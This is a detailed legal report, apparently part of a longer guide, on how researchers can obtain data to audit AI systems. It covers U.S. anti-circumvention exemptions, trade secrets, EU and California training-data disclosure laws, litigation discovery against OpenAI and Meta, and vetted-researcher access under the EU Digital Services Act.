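The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office published a notice on 28 October 2026 that grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Replies are due on 22 March 2027.

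*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), published in an investment newsletter, names six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two kinds of video-game use. None concerns AI research. If the other four don't either, trustworthiness researchers will probably have to wait until the 2030 cycle for an exemption, because petitions for new ones were due on 24 August 2026.

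The Office intends to recommend renewing the exemption for good-faith security research. Renewal is much easier than getting a new exemption. The petitioner has to explain briefly why people still need the exemption and declare that nothing important has changed. The Office then renews it unless an opponent offers evidence that the old reasoning no longer holds. The Office received 43 renewal petitions in this cycle and found meaningful opposition to only one exemption, the one for repairing medical devices.

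### Breaking locks to build a corpus

The most useful exemption for memorisation audits covers text and data mining. It lets some researchers bypass the copy protection on e-books and films to build a corpus for computer analysis. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists it as a current exemption, limited to scholarly research and teaching by researchers affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education, and by students or staff working at their direction.

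Suppose a university wants to repeat Cooper and colleagues' test with 200 e-books. It could buy permanent copies, remove the encryption, and compare the text with a model's output. Without the exemption, the publishers could seek statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the copying itself was fair use. If removing the encryption from each book counted as one act, the total would be $40,000 to $500,000.

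Journalists, independent nonprofits and evaluation firms can't use this exemption. They could avoid digital locks by buying printed copies and scanning them, which the court in *Bartz* accepted for Anthropic's books, but that takes much more work. For university researchers, the exemption goes further than Singapore's mining exception, which excludes anyone who bypasses a paywall.

The university must own its copies or have a licence with no time limit. This excludes many library e-books, which publishers rent to universities for a fixed period. The exemption also doesn't cover collections compiled specifically for mining, so a researcher can't use it to avoid paying for a publisher's ready-made dataset.

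Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the 2024 rules expanded outside researchers' access to existing corpora. Previously, a university could let researchers elsewhere use its corpus only to collaborate or to replicate its results. Now researchers at other nonprofit universities can also use it for their own mining research, through a secure connection. Researchers must keep the corpus secure, and the university must describe its security measures if a copyright owner with works in the corpus makes a reasonable request.

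The exemption lets a second university check an audit more easily by searching exactly the same text, without buying and unlocking the books again. But the first university can't put the corpus online or use the exemption to give a newspaper or an evaluation firm access. *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (Howard-Sukhil, 2024), a report from Authors Alliance, which campaigned for the exemption, identifies both the university requirement and the limits on sharing as areas for improvement.

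Publishers have tried to distinguish mining from AI development. According to Gayed, the Office told the Association of American Publishers in the October 2026 notice that researchers who meet the conditions may break digital locks to compile training datasets for AI models. An academic audit should be an easier case, because it uses the books to check a model and doesn't need to train one. The Office intends to renew the exemption, which would keep it in force until October 2030.

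### Library licences

An exemption from Section 1201 doesn't override a contract. University libraries get most of their electronic journals, newspapers and books through licences, and some of these forbid mining or the use of AI tools. Authors Alliance argues that publishers use these agreements to take away rights researchers would otherwise have under fair use. The Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026) reports that the Register has acknowledged the limits licences impose, but the rulemaking can't void such terms.

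Suppose a university subscribes to a newspaper archive and its researchers want to test whether a model has memorised the articles. They can read every article after logging in, so they may not need to bypass any access controls. Copying the articles for the comparison is probably fair use. But if the library's licence bans automated downloading, the publisher can claim breach of contract or threaten to end access for the whole university, including thousands of people not involved in the audit.

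Authors Alliance counts more than forty countries, including those of the EU, that expressly reserve text and data mining rights for research. The EU and Singapore also make many contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with those rights. American libraries have to negotiate for the same freedom in each licence. They can offer to download slowly and store the data securely in return, but that won't satisfy a publisher that sells mining access separately.

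## Do trade secrets defeat disclosure laws and court orders?

Trade secret law can bind people who never agreed to it, such as a researcher who receives documents that an employee leaked, whereas a library licence or a website's terms of use bind only those who accept them. Developers also invoke trade secrecy when a legislature or a judge orders them to disclose information, with mixed results. California's training-data law has so far survived a trade secret challenge, but most judges have refused to make one American software company show its source code to criminal defendants. Legislators also often require little disclosure because they don't want to expose trade secrets.

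### What an auditor may find out without permission

The exact proportions of a developer's training data can easily qualify as a trade secret, but a fault that customers run into whenever they use a chatbot can't, because it isn't secret.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession. Under US federal law, reverse engineering and independent discovery are also lawful ways to learn a trade secret. So an auditor who infers from a chatbot's answers that the developer trained it on a certain novel hasn't stolen a trade secret, even if the developer considers its list of sources secret.

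Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports a July 2026 ruling that helps anyone sued over such an inference in the western United States. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered.

The number of queries can matter, though. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Although anyone could look up a single quote, a federal appeals court in Atlanta accepted that taking so many could be an improper way to acquire the secret database behind them. An auditor who extracted most of a confidential database from a model's answers would be closer to the Compulife defendants than one who asked a chatbot a few thousand questions to test for political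 bias, because those answers don't reconstruct a database.

A contract can also remove the freedom to test. According to the Directive's preamble, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", although other laws may limit such agreements. A ban on reverse engineering in a developer's terms can therefore make the test a breach of contract and make what the auditor learns an unlawfully acquired secret. An evaluation firm that signs a confidentiality agreement to get deeper access usually gives up more, because the agreement may cover everything it sees.

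European and American law both make exceptions for exposing wrongdoing, but the European exceptions are broader. The Directive protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and people exercising freedom of expression, such as journalists. American federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee of an American developer could therefore safely tell a prosecutor that the company trained on pirated books, but this immunity wouldn't cover telling a university researcher.

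That gap may discourage sources more than auditors. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe AI companies suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection. Former employees are often best able to tell an auditor where the training data came from.

### The EU's public summary of training content

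The Trade Secrets Directive doesn't override laws that require disclosure in the public interest. One such law is the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Developers that release their weights openly must publish a summary too. Kochetkov calls the summary the only routine source for copyright holders who want to check whether a developer respected their opt-outs.

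The preamble to the EU AI Act asks for a summary of training data that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template that developers must follow for the summary.

| Field | What an auditor learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A broad range for each type of content | The exact amount |
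| Public datasets | The names of large ones, and a general description of the others | Which parts the developer kept |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences from rightsholders, and for what type of content | The rightsholders' names, the works and the terms |
| Other private datasets | The names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the others | The contents |
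| Crawled websites | The crawlers' names, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The remaining domains and every page address |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which of its services | What the users wrote |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and which available models produced it | The prompts and the generated text |
| Processing | The measures for respecting opt-outs and removing illegal content | How well they worked |

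The size ranges are too broad to be very useful. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could report the same range even if one had used thousands of times as much text as the other.

The list of domains is more useful. A developer that crawled 2 million domains would have to name the 200,000 that supplied the most content (smaller companies can list fewer). An auditor could check the list against archived robots.txt files, but the developer gives only an overall collection period, not the date it visited each site. If a newspaper banned crawlers halfway through that period, the auditor couldn't tell whether the developer crawled its site before or after the ban. A novelist's personal website would probably be too small to appear on the list.

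The template counts a public dataset as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, so a developer can avoid naming an important source. In its paper on the first Llama model, Meta reported 85 gigabytes of books, including Books3, in about 4.7 terabytes of text, or 1.8%. Under the template, Meta could have covered Books3 with a general description of its smaller datasets, and Richard Kadrey's complaint could not have quoted Meta's admission that it used Books3.

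The summary gives an auditor a starting point but can't replace an audit. A researcher looking for leaked test questions might learn from it that a developer used a large dataset known to contain them, but not whether the developer removed them before training.

### California's AB 2013

California requires a similar summary under Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to generative AI systems available to Californians that developers have released or substantially updated since the start of 2022. It has no exemption for small companies or openly released models. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information.

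*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, describes two of the published summaries. OpenAI groups the data for its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also names only broad categories.

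Neither summary would help much with an audit. An auditor who finds that one OpenAI model gives worse medical advice than another can't look up how their training data differed, because the company describes its systems together. Two summaries are a small sample, but other developers may well copy their level of detail because they come from large companies with many lawyers.

The law sets no penalty of its own, and a legislative committee expected the state to enforce the law through California's general unfair competition law. Until someone brings such a case, it will be unclear how much detail a disclosure must include.

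### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general three days before AB 2013 took effect. It said that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. The next day it published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets, and argued that full compliance would require more.

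The main claim relies on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can qualify as such property. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, so xAI argued that the law would destroy valuable property by making it public.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubted that xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law would succeed. A developer can say that it filters its data without revealing how, and such a high-level statement rarely qualifies as a trade secret. Even if it did, a court would weigh the economic harm to xAI against the law's public purpose, and ask whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. Hattingh thought xAI could not reasonably have assumed that such a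 new industry would stay unregulated. But he considered California's position weaker for models released before the law existed, since their developers can no longer avoid the duty to disclose by staying out of the state.

On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he reasoned that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but that xAI had argued in generalities. It hadn't said that its datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Stating such details publicly could have revealed what xAI wanted to keep secret, although it could have submitted them under seal.

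xAI came closer with its free speech claim. It argued that California was forcing it to speak, which would normally require the state to meet the strictest constitutional test. Bernal instead treated the summary as probably commercial speech, because it helps people choose between products, and applied a less demanding test. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood. Since this was only a preliminary ruling, Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, caution that any of the challenges could still succeed.

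The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court hadn't ruled, and the law remained in force.

California's defence creates a problem for auditors even if it succeeds. The state's lawyers argue that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any secret it would have to publish. Requiring less detail makes the law easier to defend, but a summary too vague to help a competitor is usually too vague to help an auditor. A ruling for California on these grounds would protect the summaries that companies now publish, but it wouldn't show that the state could require a list of datasets with the share of each.

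The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. The objection is fair morally but weaker legally, because a company's selection of public material can be a trade secret even if every item in it is public. Still, a developer has a stronger claim to secrecy for how it chose and mixed its sources than for the fact that it copied a particular author's book.

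### The failed proposal for individual works

Another California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask about individual works. The Assembly passed it 45 to 16 in May 2025, but a Senate committee shelved it on 13 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

The main objection to California's AB 412 was that nobody could comply with it. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, writes in Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that the bill requires developers to keep a list of every registered work they train on. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list that developers could compare their training data with. Some owners register a work without depositing a publicly viewable copy, and a poem posted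 on a forum may have nothing to show who owns it. Mullin expected large companies to hire compliance teams and small developers to give up.

This objection is strong against a complete list but much weaker against the version of 11 June 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyses that version, under which a developer would have to search only for works whose owners asked. The owner would supply a registration number and proof of identity, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The search would have to catch cropped images, excerpts and other slightly altered copies, for example by comparing approximate fingerprints of the content.

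Searching could still have been difficult, because a developer needs to know what a photograph looks like to search for it, and the bill said that owners didn't have to send a copy in a form suitable for training. A small image or a fingerprint might have been enough for a photograph, but a novel would have been harder to search for without the text. Each day of delay after the deadline counted as a separate violation worth at least $1,000, so a developer that answered one request 90 days late could have owed $90,000. The bill's author had agreed to give developers another 30 days to correct a failure before an owner could sue.

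Only copyright owners could make these requests, so an auditor would have had to recruit some. A writers' union could have asked about thousands of its members' books and passed the answers to a university, which could then have tested how well membership inference identifies the books used in training. The bill also exempted models trained only on datasets freely available to the public. This would have given developers a reason to publish their data, which copyright liability encourages them to hide.

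### Searching OpenAI's training data

A plaintiff can sometimes get much more than a summary. In American civil lawsuits, each side must give the other relevant evidence if the cost is proportionate to the needs of the case, a process called discovery. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how companies resist by arguing that a general description of the system is enough, or that the material is secret, private or too expensive to produce. Plaintiffs then need inside information to show why they need inside information.

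A court can use a protective order to limit who sees the evidence and what they may do with it. In a case brought by authors in California, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to show its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. Visitors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their recording devices outside.

OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which lawyers and experts for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* could search its training data for the newspapers' articles. After the *Times* had spent more than 150 hours on this work, the programs and search results on one of the machines were lost, and the newspapers could no longer use those results to show where their articles appeared in the data. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI said the newspapers had handled the system improperly.

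The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny the use of individual articles, which came to nearly 500 million requests. OpenAI called this unreasonable, and it's hard to disagree. The eventual solution was for OpenAI to run two kinds of search itself, one for the newspapers' web addresses and one for six-word sequences from their articles.

Cen and colleagues point out that these searches can miss paraphrased articles, very short excerpts, and copies on other websites that lack the original address. They can also produce false matches, since a common six-word phrase may appear in thousands of unrelated texts. Still, the searches test whether an article was in the training data far better than membership inference does, and OpenAI could run them without giving the newspapers a copy of the dataset.

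### Twenty million conversations

The same lawsuit led to a dispute over ChatGPT's logs. The newspapers wanted to know how often the chatbot reproduced their articles for real users. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, although Cen and colleagues note that it had used such conversations for training.

In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with users' identifying information removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and provide only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. The judge refused, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Both judges thought that removing this information and limiting access under the protective order would protect users well enough.

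With a sample of this kind, an auditor can estimate how often a model recites articles in normal use. Outside testing can't show this, because an auditor who chooses the prompts can show only that the model is able to recite an article. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a recited article, a random sample of 20 million would include about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the overall rate fairly well. The irrelevant conversations matter too, because nobody can calculate a rate without them.

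The logs are unsafe to publish even with names removed, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, jobs and families, and such details can identify them. The arguments for giving this sample to a few experts under a court order therefore don't justify putting it online for every researcher.

### What emerged from Meta and Workday

Meta wrote in its Llama 2 paper that it had "intentionally withheld" its data mixes for competitive reasons. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* alleged that its real reason was to avoid scrutiny from the people whose works it had copied. Discovery produced some direct evidence of this. In internal messages that became public in early 2025, employees discussed using LibGen, a large pirate library, and proposed that Meta remove files clearly marked as pirated and not mention LibGen publicly.

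The messages support the copyright explanation for secrecy, at least for this source. Meta had also asked the court to keep parts of the documents hidden, and Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that it wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. But the case doesn't show that concerns about competition are always a pretext, because LibGen was a well-known site, while the exact mixture of Meta's data could have been useful to a rival.

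The plaintiffs didn't get everything they wanted from Meta either. According to Cen and colleagues, the court narrowed discovery because the raw data was far larger than the datasets Meta had used. This kept costs down but made it harder to check what Meta had removed before training, and why.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a software company and its customers each hold part of the evidence. Derek Mobley says Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday told the court that its tools had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features.

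To measure discrimination, an expert would need each applicant's software score, the employer's decision, and the applicant's age or race, which the application may not state. Employers may hold some of this information. Courts protect companies more strongly against demands for evidence when those companies aren't parties to the lawsuit, so a plaintiff who sues only the software company or only the employer may struggle to get data from the other.

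### Why the evidence rarely reaches researchers

Protective orders usually limit confidential evidence to lawyers, experts and court staff, and require them to return or destroy it when the case ends. An academic who works as an expert may therefore know exactly what a model learned but be unable to publish it. If the parties settle before trial, most of the evidence stays confidential permanently. The public mainly sees what the lawyers quoted in their motions, which is why much more is known about embarrassing emails at Meta than about the mix of data it trains on.

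The searches also depend on the legal claim. A search for six-word sequences from *The New York Times* doesn't show whether the data contains a benchmark's questions or thousands of medical records. Researchers would need a different search to find that out, and they have no right to request one in somebody else's lawsuit.

Many plaintiffs never obtain a disclosure order. Cen and colleagues looked at 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. One California court thought published descriptions and validation studies were enough, even though the program's developer had produced much of that evidence and was a witness for the prosecution.

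Such a decision can leave flaws hidden, as a similar program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, shows. In 2016 a federal court in New York ordered the release of its source code to a defendant's lawyers. An audit found that the program left out some parts of the DNA that carried little information, a step that the published method didn't mention and that could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. A protective order kept the code confidential, but the news organisation ProPublica asked the court to lift it and published the code in 2017. Other experts could then check the finding, which helped a defendant in New Jersey persuade a court to order access to TrueAllele.

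### Disclosure to fewer people

Developers have a serious argument for keeping their data mixes from competitors, because no court can restore a secret once it is public. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. This is plausible if a developer has found an obscure archive that greatly improves its model, but much less so for well-known sources that nearly every developer uses.

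But the argument mainly concerns publication. A developer can let an auditor examine a secret without revealing it to competitors, and several arrangements already exist in some form:

- Anyone can see the names of the main sources and total amounts.
- A copyright owner can ask whether a particular work was in the data.
- An auditor can send searches that the developer runs, as in the *Times* case.
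- An approved expert can inspect the full data in a secure environment, but take away only statistics and short extracts.

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A developer that won't release a dataset could provide a representative sample, and one that won't release source code could provide internal test results or supervised access to the model. They propose that judges first identify what the legal claim requires, then look for reasonable alternatives. Matulionyte reaches a similar conclusion about copyright in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*. Publishing datasets, summarising them and having someone certify them each suit only some kinds of data, so Matulionyte argues that the law should be flexible about the method and hold developers accountable for the result.

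Confidential access works only if the auditor can trust the data and publish the findings. A developer could leave out an embarrassing dataset, and the lost search results in the *Times* case show how much an auditor depends on whoever runs the machines. When training begins, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each dataset, which reveals nothing about the contents. An auditor could later use it to confirm that the files hadn't been altered, though not that the developer had listed every dataset. An access agreement should also let the developer remove specific secrets from the report but not suppress its conclusions.

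Hattingh accepts that giving the information to regulators could serve part of the public interest, but he also gives the best reason for publishing some of it, which is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. An ingredient is sometimes found to be toxic only after it has appeared on labels for years. A regulator with a small staff will look for the problems it already knows about. With a public list of sources, a doctor, a linguist or a novelist can notice something that neither the developer nor the regulator thought to check.

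## Can researchers use the EU Digital Services Act to obtain data about AI services?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers request a company's internal data without suing. They can do this only for services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

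Researchers had filed 49 applications for internal data under this procedure by May 2026, and regulators had apparently approved none by mid-September.

### Public and non-public data

Article 40 of the DSA treats public and non-public data differently. Under paragraph 12, researchers apply directly to the company for data that is publicly accessible on its service, such as public posts. Under paragraph 4, they apply to a national regulator for data that only the company can see. The law calls those who succeed vetted researchers. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the conditions:

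| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation |
| Who handles the application | The company | A national regulator |
| Purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, or assessing what the company does about those risks |
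| Publishing the results | No specific duty | Free of charge |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | Normally 80 working days for the regulator's decision |

The systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children. A study of whether a chatbot discriminates fits this list easily, but a check for leaked benchmark questions would be hard to fit in, even if it were useful to other auditors.

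Paragraph 12 may not yield much data about ChatGPT. A social network has millions of posts that anyone can read, but a chatbot writes an answer only when someone asks, and usually only that person sees it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Researchers could argue that this includes any answer the public can get by asking, and that OpenAI must therefore let them send questions by script. OpenAI could reply that an answer ChatGPT hasn't generated yet isn't data.

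OpenAI must also publish a publicly searchable repository of the ads it shows in ChatGPT. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations where their products may be relevant, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. If the repository included these hints, an auditor could check whether a company had asked for its ads to appear beside conversations about health symptoms, for example. But the DSA requires this kind of detail only for ads aimed at particular groups of users, and OpenAI might argue that hints target conversations rather than groups of users.

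### How a request for internal data works

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), usually called the delegated act, has governed requests for non-public data since 29 October 2025. Researchers apply through an online portal. They must disclose their funding and show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project, need the requested data, and can keep it secure. "Research organisation" is defined as in the EU's copyright exception for scientific text and data mining, so evaluation firms that pay profits to their owners generally can't apply.

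Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that supervises the DSA. Researchers may apply to the coordinator in their own country for an initial assessment, but the coordinator in the country where the company is established makes the decision. For most of the very large services, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which accepts applications only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. It will probably handle requests about ChatGPT too. A log from Coimisiún na Meán (2026) mentions a meeting with OpenAI's Irish company.

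If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the start date, end date and conditions of access. It also publishes an overview of the request, so later applicants can see what kinds of request succeed.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative, such as different data that serves the same research purpose (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025, *Regulating pressing systemic risks*). The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions.

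A company that disagrees with the decision has five working days to request mediation, which the company must pay for and the coordinator can decline. The two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last another 40. If it fails, the coordinator's decision stands. A case that used all the time allowed would take nearly eight months, not counting any extension or court challenge. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the law firm Matheson, says a company could also appeal against the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law.

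### Secure processing environments

For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. The environment's operator must give each researcher an individual login, restrict them to the approved data, log their access, and provide enough computing power for the project. The company can't restrict standard analysis tools in a way that hinders the research unless the reasoned request specifies the restriction. It must also supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes.

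Either a third party or the company itself can operate the environment. If OpenAI ran the environment, it might learn from the logs what the auditors were looking for. Another reason to prefer a third party is that the newspapers lost search results in their case against OpenAI.

### Does the designation cover more than search?

Vermeulen and Lemoine cite a figure of 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function, but many people use the chatbot without searching the web. The European Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and OpenAI didn't contest this. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, doesn't explain whether the duties extend to ordinary chat. Two days later, Mast (2026) noted in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the decision itself was still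 unpublished.

The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service, which is a precedent for a narrow reading. But the DSA requires companies to assess risks from their service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. They also argue that the model's whole design, from its training data to the ranking of its output, affects the information that search users receive.

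An auditor's chances probably depend on how closely the data relates to search:

| What the auditor wants | Argument for access | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that ChatGPT retrieved and cited | They are part of the search service | Users' privacy |
| Rules and tests for choosing sources | The delegated act mentions recommendation data and test results | Trade secrets |
| Answers written without a web search | Chat is a related system | The Commission designated a search engine |
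| Training data | It affects answers to searches | The AI Act already regulates the model |
| Weights | They determine how the model uses sources | A leak would be very damaging |

The legislation doesn't settle these disputes, because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that platforms read the word narrowly, to mean predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised numbers. The delegated act's examples are broader, and include what individual users saw, tests of new features, and changes to content moderation systems. They don't include training data or weights, although the list is explicitly open to new kinds of data.

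Mast suggests that the AI Act could deal with risks from the model and the DSA with how people use the service. OpenAI could use such a division to resist a request for training data. A request for the whole corpus would be hard to justify as necessary and proportionate. Auditors would have a better chance with a specific question, such as whether the training data included a known network of propaganda sites.

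Auditors can't use Article 40 to compare ChatGPT with most rival chatbots, because most rivals aren't on the Commission's list of designated services. As of October, the Commission had last updated the list in August, when it added ChatGPT as the first language model (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Mast expects other chatbots with search functions to follow once they have enough users. Auditors can more easily get data about AI features inside services already on the list, such as the summaries in Google Search or the chatbot Grok on X.

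### An audit of election answers

Suppose a French university team wants to know how ChatGPT chooses sources when people ask about France's presidential election in spring 2027. The Act lists effects on elections among its systemic risks, so the topic qualifies. The team can ask ChatGPT its own questions and record the links, but it can't see what real voters asked or which pages ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite.

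ChatGPT decides by itself when to search the web, and an algorithm selects the pages to fetch, use and cite. For the six weeks before the vote, the team could request:

- a random sample of election questions that led to a web search, with identifying details removed
- the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for each question, and the ones it cited
- the number of users who clicked each link
- a record of changes to the selection system, with the results of any tests

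For example, the sample might contain 10,000 answers, with ChatGPT retrieving 20 pages and citing four for each. A regional newspaper might account for 10,000 of the 200,000 retrieved pages (5%) but only 400 of the 40,000 citations (1%). The team could see from outside that ChatGPT rarely cites the newspaper, but would need the internal data to learn that the search had found its articles and that ChatGPT had dropped most of them at a later step. The team would then know where to look for the cause.

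The team would first have to explain why it can't rely on public data, in this case the answers to its own questions. It could say that invented questions may differ from those of real voters. The data it requests would also be sensitive, because questions about an election can reveal political opinions even after OpenAI removes the names. In its application, the team would need to give a legal basis for handling this data and show that it had assessed the risks.

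Some of the data researchers request may not exist. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that ChatGPT combines its sources into one answer instead of a ranked list, so it is less obvious which information the system prioritised. OpenAI may have a record of every page ChatGPT retrieved but not of how much each page influenced the wording. If so, OpenAI could ask the coordinator to drop the request for data on each page's influence.

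OpenAI could reasonably object to revealing its exact ranking rules, since competitors could copy them and websites could exploit them. This objection is much weaker if the team views a list of retrieved pages in a secure environment. OpenAI might also offer to run the analysis itself and send the team the results.

The team should be wary of that offer. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports, based on meetings with several platforms, that some preferred such arrangements to sharing data directly. It cites a collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election. The published research made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were, because it didn't reveal that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms. A record of changes to ChatGPT's selection system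 would help the team avoid the same mistake.

Even a successful request would come too late to improve the answers that voters get. If the team applied on 4 January 2027, the coordinator's 80 working days would end in late April, after the first round of voting. The team could still find out what went wrong in time for the next election.

### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how their request for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election failed in February 2026. Their three-person team, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content and how TikTok moderated it. The team applied on the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days for the Irish regulator's answer.

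The application failed five of the seven criteria. The team hadn't proved that its members were university researchers, because the documents weren't in a language the regulator accepts. It also hadn't explained well enough why it needed the data, how it would keep the data secure, what it would publish, or why it was independent of commercial interests. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and note that they applied before the regulators had published detailed guidance.

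Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A small nonprofit may have none of these. They also expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing the data outside the team, which would make it hard for reviewers or a second group of auditors to check the findings.

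The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch made a request closer to an AI audit, concerning AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. A newspaper can count the readers who arrive from Google but not those who read the summary and never click, so outsiders need Google's data to measure the loss of readers.

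AlgorithmWatch sent this request to the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules. It had already asked for data about chatbots before the 2024 European Parliament elections, but the EU then took 20 months to bring the procedure into effect.

Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for its study of AI Overviews. But less than two weeks later, the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference that regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). AlgorithmWatch had therefore probably applied for the data but not received it.

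*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May, mostly about social media, though some covered AI features. A Commission official said that week that the process was improving and regulators were getting closer to granting access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Many applications were still under review, so the lack of approvals so far is mainly evidence of a slow process, not of how many requests will eventually succeed.

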